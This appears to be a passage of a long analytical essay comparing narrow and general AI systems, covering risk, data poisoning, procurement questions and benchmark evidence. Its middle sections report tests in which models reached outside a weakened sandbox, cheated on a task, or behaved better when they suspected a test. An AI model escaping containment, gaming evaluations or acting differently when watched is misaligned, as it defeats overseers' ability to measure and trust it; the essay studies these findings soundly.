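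Someone who wants to do serious damage usually lacks the skill, and a capable model can supply it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An attacker who takes over a hospital's general-purpose agent gets a skilled assistant that already has a login, rather than a tool that can only read scans.

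This mechanism is a stronger reason to limit building and selling such models than to limit using them. A criminal who can rent a model for $168 can still do so if a hospital decides not to use that model for paperwork. The hospital's decision reduces only the danger that someone will turn its own agent against it, and restricting the agent's permissions would achieve much of the same reduction.

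### Poisoned and leaked data

El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry instead about the data used to train general models. Developers collect it from a huge number of sources, and an attacker who controls any one of them can *poison* the data by planting examples that teach the model something false or harmful. Defences often work by flagging examples that differ from the rest. A doctored image may stand out in a collection of chest X-rays from similar machines, but a malicious example is harder to spot in a mixture of poems, legal forms and computer code, because the legitimate ones already differ so much from one another.

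Training a model on data from several sources can also expose private information. A hospital might publish ages, postcodes and admission dates without names, and a local newspaper might report that a named person was admitted on a certain day. Neither reveals a diagnosis by itself, but a model trained on both can connect them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think a general model can do this more easily, even when its developers use differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide each individual's contribution.

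Pooling also offers some protection, which this argument leaves out, because each saboteur supplies a smaller share of the data. A saboteur's 1,000 records make up 10% of a hospital's collection of 10,000, but only 0.1% of a pool of a million. However, pooling also gives more people the chance to try, and a successful attack reaches every user and every task. Which effect is larger probably varies from case to case.

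The argument also concerns the breadth of the training data, which is different from capability. If a developer adapts a general model to read scans, the adapted model may inherit the effects of any poisoned data used to train the original. Only a system trained from the start on carefully chosen data gets the full protection against poisoning.

### Yudkowsky's minimality principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the first to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, proposes that the first very advanced AI should use the least dangerous thinking that achieves its purpose. He calls this the *minimality principle*.

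He has an unusual purpose in mind for the system, which is to prevent disasters caused by other systems like it. He assumes that others will soon build the same thing, and that one of their systems could destroy the world about six months later. The first developers therefore cannot make the world safe by leaving their own system switched off. They need it to act, but every increase in its power makes the system itself more dangerous.

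Yudkowsky distinguishes a risky plan from risky thinking. Suppose a system could achieve its purpose either by designing equipment for a factory that might explode or by persuading world leaders to sign a treaty. The factory is more physically dangerous, but by Yudkowsky's rule it may still be the safer plan. Designing the equipment requires only engineering, while persuading the leaders requires a detailed grasp of how to manipulate people, which the system could also use on its operators.

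He also applies the rule inside the system. Searching for ways to reach a goal by any means, from any field, is dangerous but may sometimes be necessary. For routine work, the system should search within one field. The wider search should be rare and visible to the programmers, and should go ahead only with their explicit permission and a check of the results. General-purpose agents now do nearly the opposite, drawing on whatever knowledge seems useful without asking. Designs that penalise effort or limit optimisation have the same aim as his rule.

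In terms of the simple model, Yudkowsky accepts that risk rises with capability but sets n very high, because stopping every rival would take a very capable system. His principle does not support modest AI in general, and it is much weaker without the assumption about rivals. If governments could stop all developers at once, as Aguirre proposes, nobody would need an AI system to do it, and the least dangerous choice would be not to build one.

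Limiting a kind of thinking is also difficult in practice, because programmers have to recognise it when it happens, and nobody can reliably do that by looking at the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

### Models that are safe because they are limited

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

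This is good evidence for the premise, since a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, unless something else keeps it safe. But it is an expert judgement, not a measurement of how much risk rises with capability. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A year earlier, METR had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low.

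Limited capability protects only temporarily. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, task length grows about sixfold in a year, and newer models have exceeded that projection. Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research is another example. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from this use was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

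The change may also be sudden. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from the newest models is low, but he doubts that the company's methods would catch a sudden jump in biological weapons capabilities in advance.

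### More capable models that misbehave less

The best evidence that risk doesn't rise steadily with capability comes from Anthropic. Its Mythos 5.2 model is better than its predecessors at finding security flaws. In one test it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, another Claude model. Anthropic also tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The less capable Mythos 5 did so in 39%.

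Expected harm is the chance of a harmful act multiplied by the damage it does. Between these two versions, the chance fell by a factor of more than twelve, at least in this test. This kind of risk would have risen only if the damage from a typical escape had grown by an even larger factor.

Anthropic also changed how it trained the model, so the fall does not mean that capability made the model safer. Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although it was clearly worse at finding flaws. So willingness to leave the sandbox seems to depend more on training than on skill. A fair test of the premise would compare models of different capability that had the same safety training.

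OpenAI similarly reports, for misuse, that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company credits new training techniques. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded, and the attacker would then have help from a model much better at hacking than Sol. Better refusals lower the risk while greater skill raises it, and we can't tell from these figures which effect is larger.

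Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most models of late 2025 fairly well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

### When a model notices the test

Both sets of results are harder to interpret if models act differently when they suspect a test. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

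One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

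If Mythos 5.2 were as willing to break out of the sandbox as Mythos 5, but always held back when it suspected a test, it would have to be suspicious in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. That is far above the 43% in the audits, but the audits counted only cases where suspicion influenced a choice, and they used different scenarios. In a separate government test, AISI found that a pre-release version at least considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though considering the possibility is very different from acting on it. Most of the improvement may well be real, but these figures don't rule out that much of it came from the model suspecting a test.

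The problem affects the cyber results less. A model that suspects a test might hide an ability or behave unusually well, but it cannot break into a network unless it has the skill. Zero Energy is therefore solid evidence of skill, while a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good intentions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on existing tests.

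Hardly any task requires an AI system to notice when it is being tested, but this ability has grown along with general capability. It adds to the risk indirectly, by making every other risk harder to measure. A mammogram reader that takes an image and returns a score cannot tell a trial from ordinary clinical use, so doctors can trust its trial results much more.

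## Deciding whether a task needs general capability

To judge whether a capability is excessive, we first have to decide how much the task needs. That depends on how good the result has to be and what else could do the work, as well as the task itself. Naming the task is therefore rarely enough, though people often treat it as enough when they assume that chess obviously needs a narrow system and office work a general one.

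### What "needed" means

A task needs general capability to meet a given standard if no narrower option that the buyer can get and afford can meet it. The options include ordinary software and people, as well as narrow AI systems.

Suppose a hospital wants to give patients their discharge instructions in Polish. If every patient gets one of forty standard leaflets, a translator can do them all once, and the hospital needs no AI. If doctors write new instructions for each patient, a system needs a broad knowledge of language to translate whatever they write.

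Whether a task needs general capability also depends on how good the result must be. A rough translation is good enough for a car park's opening hours, but not for the number of tablets to take. Raising the standard rules out weaker options first, and a high enough standard rules out general systems too.

The alternatives can change within a day, even when the task and the standard stay the same. An interpreter may be available at noon but not at three in the morning.

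Vendors can make almost any general product look necessary by describing the task broadly. Confirming an appointment does not need a general system, but it can seem to when it is described as "patient communication". Critics can make the opposite mistake by dividing the work into pieces so small that each looks narrow, and forgetting that someone has to put the pieces back together.

Buyers also tend to overlook ordinary software. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes a test in which models had to find the words at two random positions in a text. Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, succeeded 80% of the time and beat Qwen3 235B, which is twice its size. Language models cannot reliably count words in a long text without code, and the larger model's output sometimes expressed doubt that its code had run properly. A programmer could write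 a few lines of code to do this job without a model.

### Four questions to ask about a task

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe what developers need in order to build and check a narrow AI system. Their account suggests four questions for a buyer:

1. Can anyone measure success? A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, but no test can confirm that a letter of condolence was a good one.
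2. Are the inputs predictable? A form with fixed fields is much easier to handle than an inbox.
3. Is there suitable data? Developers need past cases with known answers, from conditions like those in which the system will work.
4. What does an error cost? This depends on who will eventually rely on the output, who may not be the person who asked for it.

If the first three answers are yes, a narrow system is probably feasible, and the buyer should look for one before considering a broader one. The buyer can sometimes change an answer, for example by replacing a free-text box with a form.

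The more harm an error could do, the more evidence a buyer should want before relying on any system. A general system is a reasonable choice for a task that no narrow system can do, provided errors would do little harm. If nobody can measure success at a task, nobody can build a narrow system for it or show that a general one is good enough. When errors in such a task would do serious harm, the best decision may be to leave it to people.

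| Task | Can anyone measure success? | Predictable inputs? | Suitable data? | Cost of an error | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes | Yes | Usually wasted laboratory time | Narrow system |
| Reading mammograms | Mostly, from biopsies and later diagnoses | Yes | Yes | A missed cancer | Narrow system, after trials |
| Suggesting names for a newsletter | No | No | Little | Almost nothing | General system |
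| Summarising police files for a child-protection decision | Only in part | No | Little | A child left in danger | People, until better evidence exists |

### A parsimony rule for public bodies

Relins and Birks, of the University of Leeds, recommend *technological parsimony* in a July 2026 paper mainly about British policing. Under this principle, a public body should prefer a narrow tool where one could solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. A body that chooses a general system should document why no narrow tool was viable, so that it adopts general AI because the technology is "necessary, not merely convenient".

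Their main reason is that building a narrow tool forces people to do much of the safety work. The developers of a face-matching system have to define what counts as a correct match, collect labelled examples and count the errors. They can then compare error rates between ethnic groups, and vary the inputs to see which ones affect the result. An agency that writes a prompt for a general model can skip all of this. Narrow tools also take a lot of time and money to build, which keeps their number low enough for regulators to examine them.

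Free text is harder to check. A summary can leave out an important fact even if every sentence in it is true. Word choice can also show bias, for example when a model calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" and similar behaviour by another group "distressed". General models also produce fluent explanations of their answers, but Relins and Birks cite experiments in which these explanations often did not reflect what had determined the answer.

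They doubt that human review can make up for this. An officer who receives a risk score can weigh it against facts the tool did not have. But the officer can only find out what a summary of a hundred pages leaves out by reading all of them, so the summary saves no time. They also don't think agencies can solve the problem by keeping general AI to low-stakes work, because a summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to act on a concern about a child.

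An agency that followed the rule would have to look for a narrow alternative before each purchase. Relins and Birks count any tool built on a general model as general, however specialised it looks. If a general model performs even one step of a longer process, they treat the whole process as general. They admit that agencies will often find no viable narrow tool, because the data do not exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high.

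In addition to a documented search, Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general AI until researchers have methods and findings specific to policing. An independent regulator would decide when there was enough evidence and could demand new tests whenever a model changed.

Much of their argument is about free text, and it is weaker against general models that produce simpler output. Suppose a force uses a general model only to sort incoming reports into five categories. It can test the model on 2,000 reports that officers have already sorted, count the errors and compare them between groups, just as it would with a purpose-built classifier. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

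Their objection to human review also seems too broad. If a summary links each statement to a line in the original file, an officer can check those statements quickly, although checking them will not reveal what the summary left out.

The word "viable" is another weak point, because a force that wants a general system can always conclude that the alternatives cost too much. Its written reasons will make little difference if nobody outside the force reads them. The record would be more useful if it stated the task, the standard and the alternatives the force had tried, so that outsiders could challenge each one. A narrow tool can still be a poor one. COMPAS, a narrow tool for predicting arrests, did no better than a list of three rules.

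### Two narrow systems that work

AlphaFold is the best-known success of a narrow system. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered the second version of AlphaFold in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. The next-best team's error was almost three times as large.

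DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Keep The Future Human, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

Protein folding suited a narrow system unusually well because the input is a string of letters, laboratories can check the answer, and decades of experiments had produced well over 100,000 measured shapes to learn from. AlphaFold does not determine which protein is worth studying, or whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient.

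The Swedish mammography trial is better evidence about everyday use because it followed real patients. Its detection rates, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, are the share of all cancers that were found at screening rather than diagnosed between screenings. This share can therefore rise if screening finds more tumours that would never have caused harm.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a more informative measure, since they include tumours that screening missed and tumours that grew fast. The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93, a difference of about 12% that was not statistically significant. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, and it met that standard.

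Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had also had 93 cancers between screenings, screening would still have caught 338 of its 431 cancers, or 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and nobody yet knows how many of the additional cancers would have become dangerous.

Interim results had shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings. This reduction came from dropping the second reading for most women, so a country that already uses one radiologist per mammogram would not get it.

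People cite these two systems because they succeeded, and both do tasks that easily pass the first three questions. They are good evidence of what narrow systems can do on suitable tasks, but not of how common such tasks are.

### How much intelligence everyday use takes

The Singapore Consensus argues that tasks very often do not need state-of-the-art intelligence. It calls for research on *intelligence-bounded systems*, whose intelligence is matched to the difficulty and danger of a particular use. As evidence, it points to the many people who ask chatbots for simple facts, summaries or ideas, citing a large study of ChatGPT.

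In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, without any person reading them. Six of the seven authors had positions at OpenAI. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up about 77% of conversations. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and did neither in the remaining 11%.

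These categories do not measure difficulty. The researchers' examples of asking include who was president after Lincoln, which almost any model can answer, and what to look for in a health plan, which may take a detailed understanding of someone's health and finances. Rewriting an email might be trivial or very delicate.

The sample also covers only consumer plans. Programming made up 4.2% of its messages, compared with 33% of work-related conversations with Claude in a separate study. OpenAI warns that even its data for September 2026 probably underrepresent business and technical use, because they exclude enterprise customers and its programming agent, Codex. Early in 2026, OpenAI (2026) found that people using consumer plans for work were turning to more specialised tasks, with health-related documentation among the fastest-growing.

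Giving real questions to weaker models is a more direct test. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million questions to more than 20 models that can run on a personal computer, though the largest needs an expensive one. Roughly half of the questions were real chatbot prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The best single model handled 71.3% of the questions, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. The newer model did much better on chat (88.9%) than on the main set of reasoning problems (64.9%).

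The paper's headline figure of 88.7% is higher because it counts a question as answered if any of the small models got it right. A real user has to choose a model before seeing the answers. A larger group is also more likely to include a correct answer by chance, particularly on the multiple-choice questions that formed a small part of the test. If 20 models each guessed at random among ten options, at least one would be right about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models are more accurate than random guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, but 71.3% is still the safer figure for a user choosing one model.

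For chat prompts, a small model passed if a judging model rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025. The same answers would presumably pass less often against the best models of late 2026, although small models have also improved. Even counting the best answer from any small model, coverage was only about 60% in architecture and engineering, compared with more than 93% in creative fields and the humanities.

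Small models can still be general. Those that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested will attempt a poem, a diagnosis or a computer program, as larger ones will. Their results support using less intelligent models for everyday questions, but not narrower ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe, a tax form and a rash on the same evening needs a wide range of abilities more than high intelligence. Even so, Aguirre's scheme places a small language model that cannot act by itself among the least troublesome kinds of AI.

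### Small models inside agents

An agent's work is often more repetitive than a chatbot's. It may interpret a command, call a tool in a fixed format and fill in a template thousands of times a day. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues argue that small language models can handle most of these steps. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters.

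"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" cites xLAM-2-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. It also estimates that a model with seven billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. To replace a large model, a company would record the agent's requests, group the ones that recur and further train a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples of each kind. This training makes the small model narrower.

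Belcak and colleagues estimated the share of requests to large models that small models could handle in three open-source agents: 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through the screen. They judged this from what each agent does, and did not swap the models to check that the agents still worked.

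Such an experiment would be worth doing because errors accumulate. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A small model that seems almost as good as a larger one on single steps may be much worse over a whole job.

The usual objection to small models is that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that extra training can make the small model reliable enough, and that agents break problems into steps too simple for deep understanding to matter. This reply works when "reliable enough" has a definite meaning, as when a program must produce a correctly formatted date, but it fails when the buyer wants the best result available, as in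 a difficult negotiation. Belcak and colleagues also accept that large shared models might be cheaper, because a provider can keep its machines busy with many customers' requests.

The chipmaker NVIDIA presents the paper as its own and has a commercial interest in this argument. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI* recommends small models to businesses while promoting the company's Nemotron models and the NeMo software for adapting them. It concedes that small models do not score best on every benchmark, and still recommends large ones for open-ended conversation and for complex problems that are hard to divide. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run the largest models, so it stands to gain whether businesses choose small models or large ones.

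*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, also recommends small models by default, but its exceptions include safety-critical judgements that require nuance, for which it recommends a large model. This conflicts with the advice of Relins and Birks, who would keep general AI out of consequential police decisions until someone can show that it works. The survey's advice depends on which model is more likely to be right, whereas Relins and Birks want to know whether anyone can check that it is. An agency could accept both points and conclude that neither kind of model should make the decision.

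Even if the estimate for MetaGPT is correct, 40% of its requests would still need a large model. Its owner would save money and send less data to that model.

### How far Aguirre's claim holds

Aguirre goes much further than any of these researchers, claiming that tools can give humanity almost everything it wants from AI. He argues that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have, that many of the most capable systems are narrow, and that scientists with better tools can speed up research themselves. Keep The Future Human quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". In making this forecast, Webb assumed that developers would keep refining models of that size.

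Aguirre's "tools" include narrow systems, the human-level systems he would accept under human control, and highly intelligent general systems that only answer questions. His claim could therefore be true even if most tasks needed general capability, as long as they did not need high autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once.

The evidence supports him on routine questions, many steps inside agents, and well-defined predictions such as protein shapes. But most of this evidence is based on counts of tasks, and tasks differ enormously in value. If 99 requests are worth $1 each and one is worth $1,000, a system that handles only the 99 covers 99% of the requests but 9% of the value. Usage data also record only what people ask of existing products, so they don't show how much people would pay for something no chatbot can yet provide, such as a cure for a disease.

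Aguirre expects biologists and doctors with powerful tools to find such cures. AlphaFold is evidence for his view on one step of that research, which had a clear question, plentiful data and an answer that a laboratory could check. Choosing which disease mechanism to pursue, or working out why a promising drug failed, lacks all three, and no result like AlphaFold's exists for that kind of work.

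## What general capability adds, and what is lost without it

AlphaFold and the AI in the Swedish mammography trial both do jobs that people can describe exactly and check afterwards. A critic of restraint can accept all the evidence for such systems and still think bounded AI falls well short of what people want. Broad capability can make a system better at a single task. General models have overtaken many specialised ones, and in 2026 they produced results in mathematics and medicine that no narrow tool had matched.

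### Why breadth can help with a single task

Asturian, a language of northern Spain, has few speakers and little written text, so a system trained only on Asturian will translate it badly. Spanish is closely related and has far more text, and a model trained on both languages can apply much of what it learns from Spanish to Asturian. Some less obviously similar tasks also share structure. For example, a model that has learned to track variables through a computer program may follow the steps of a proof more easily.

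Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the early example of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text of every kind and only afterwards adapted to specific jobs such as programming. He suspects that this may be the only practical route for work with hardly any data of its own, such as designing a good railway system, because there is no large set of past railways rated for quality to train on.

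Some knowledge is also hard to write down. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who argue for specialisation, acknowledge this, quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced hospital receptionist can often hear which callers should not wait, but would struggle to write instructions for doing so. This is mainly a reason to let systems learn from examples, which narrow networks also do. It favours broader systems only when the relevant knowledge lies outside the task's own records, such as what the receptionist learned about frightened people before taking the job.

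Rare cases pose a similar problem for narrow systems. Suppose that 500 different oddities, from a swallowed key to an obsolete implant, each appear in one of every 10,000 chest X-rays. About 5% of scans then contain one, but a training set of 100,000 scans has only about ten examples of each. A narrow model must learn the outline of a key from those ten, while a model also trained on ordinary photographs has had thousands of keys to learn from. Broad training does not guarantee accuracy, though. GPT-5.4 often invented abnormalities in normal brain scans when the question suggested them.

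### Stein's paradox with three numbers

Stein's paradox, the statistical argument for learning from everything at once, is easier to judge with actual numbers. Suppose three instruments measure three unrelated things, say a parcel's weight, a pond's temperature and a battery's voltage, in units that give each reading a random error with a variance of one. They read 1, 2 and 2. The natural estimates of the true values are also 1, 2 and 2, but the statistician Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that a better method exists. He and Willard James later published this one:

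estimate = (1 − (p − 2)/S) × reading

Here p is the number of readings and S is the sum of their squares. With three readings of 1, 2 and 2, S = 1² + 2² + 2² = 9, so the shrinkage factor is 1 − 1/9, and the estimates become about 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78.

The method works because noise tends to make a set of readings too large. On average, the sum of their squares exceeds the sum of the squared true values by one for every reading, and pulling all the readings towards zero corrects part of the excess. People call the result a paradox because the pond and battery readings help to decide how far to move the parcel's weight. With three or more readings, this method beats the raw numbers whatever the true values are, which no method can do with only one or two.

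The guarantee covers only the sum of the expected squared errors, so the estimate for an individual task can get worse. Suppose the true values are 0, 1 and 3, and each raw reading has an expected squared error of 1, for a total of 3. Shrinking lowers the total to about 2.89 but raises the third estimate's error from 1 to 1.49. The guarantee also holds only on average over many repetitions, because the raw readings will sometimes happen to be exactly right, and then any change makes them worse.

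The size of the gain varies widely. If all three true values are zero, the expected total squared error falls from 3 to 2. If they are 10, 20 and 20, it falls by only about 0.001. Gains are often larger when the quantities are similar and the method pulls the estimates towards their shared average. In 1977, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris applied this method to the early-season batting averages of 18 baseball players. Their predictions for the rest of the season had less than a third of the total squared error of the raw averages. Their estimate for Roberto Clemente, the best hitter of the 18, was slightly worse than his raw average because the method had pulled it towards the group's average.

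A buyer with one task should therefore be careful with this argument. A method that lowers total error over brain scans, poems and tax forms is not guaranteed to lower it for a hospital that cares only about brain scans, and a patient with an unusual brain may be in Clemente's position. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat Stein's paradox as one possible theoretical basis for the success of models that learn from varied data. It seems closer to an analogy, because the theorem concerns simple estimates with noise of a known size, and a language model is very different.

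They reply that pooling takes computing power and carries a risk from bad data. They point out that scientists could in principle all study everything together, but have organised themselves into specialised communities. Recommendation systems benefit greatly from pooling, because the tastes of similar users help to predict what somebody will want to watch, but it has also given fake accounts enormous influence over what billions of people see.

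The reply about cost is weakening as computing gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The reply about data is as strong as before, because cheaper computing doesn't make data more trustworthy.

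### When specialised models lose

In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a mixture that was about half financial text, and Google adapted a general model into Med-PaLM 2 for medicine. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not specialised for either field, soon did better on several of the same tests. Microsoft researchers used prompting alone to get it to 90.2% on a set of US medical licensing questions, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. All these models are now long out of date, and the comparison with BloombergGPT was uneven because GPT-4 was probably much larger.

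OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a closer comparison. It involved o1, a general reasoning model; o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils; and early versions of o3, the next general model.

To make o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 further training on hard programming problems and then built a contest strategy by hand. Engineers split each problem into its scored subtasks. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and also wrote random test inputs. The system ran the programs on these inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants have.

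For o3, OpenAI dropped nearly all of this. The model received each problem whole and wrote 1,024 programs. The system then submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The ratings below come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a site that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score out of 600, with 50 submissions per problem |
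|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 156 (choosing submissions at random) |
| o1-ioi with the full contest strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The o1-ioi score of 213 comes from the live contest, where the system had ten hours for six problems and finished in the 49th percentile. A gold medal took about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, so it was writing programs good enough for gold but failing to select them for submission. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, which were newer than its training data.

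Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, 134 from extra training and 407 from a hand-built strategy. But o3 was rated 1,051 points above o1, so specialisation added only about half as much as one generation of general progress. o3 was therefore 510 points ahead of o1-ioi, the specialised version of o1. On a chess-style scale, the stronger player should win about 95% of the time with that lead. The hand-built strategy also became unnecessary, because o3 had learned a similar one during training. When answers were hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow, simple program and used it to check a faster one.

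The comparison does not isolate the effect of generality, because o3 was also trained with much more computing power than o1. The version of o3 that took the IOI test was also later than the one with the Codeforces rating, and had newer data. A fair test would train a programming specialist with as much computing power as o3 and compare the two. But a buyer in 2025 had to choose between existing systems, and o3 was better at contests and could also do many other things.

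The same happened in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both specialised for mathematics, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later a version of Google's general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary English. The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without insights from that kind of study. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, writes that his group has had to accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for the pattern that general methods with more computation repeatedly outperform methods that build in human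 expertise.

### When they win

Engineers still specialise when they want the best score. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a team that tried a general method for contest programming and then built a separate model and procedure for IOI 2026, using the previous year's problems to choose the adaptations. Such teams can start from a better general model each time one is released, so a specialist can lead for a while even if the next general model overtakes it.

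Some specialist models have larger leads. Neuro-VL has one over GPT-5.4 on brain scans, and even GPT-6 Astra is far behind specialists on pathology and satellite images. In these areas the data are unusual and often private, and the answer may have to be a precise location. General models learn mostly from material posted online, which includes few labelled biopsy slides. These leads could shrink. Astra has already passed a dedicated model at detecting objects in photographs, a task with plentiful public data.

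Even the specialised systems that perform best often depend on general models. Neuro-VL contains one, and o1-ioi began as o1. A strict limit on general models would therefore also hold back many specialised systems, although AlphaFold shows that some can do without them. People who want narrow products might still accept general models inside them, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues do when they count only the services that outsiders can request. People who object to the underlying capability would also have to give up the specialised systems that depend on it.

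### The mathematical results of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. Mathematicians resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and their previous record for a single year was four. Few of the AI results are lucky finds of a single exception to a rule. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spaced and was probably the most famous open problem of all.

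Much of this work came from the same general models that companies sell for office tasks. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI gave an internal version of Astra, its "next major model" at the time, ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. The model solved each for less than $2,000, though OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

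A much larger release in October gave a clearer count of the problems attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. An average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for work at this level. The model still failed on more than nine in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems.

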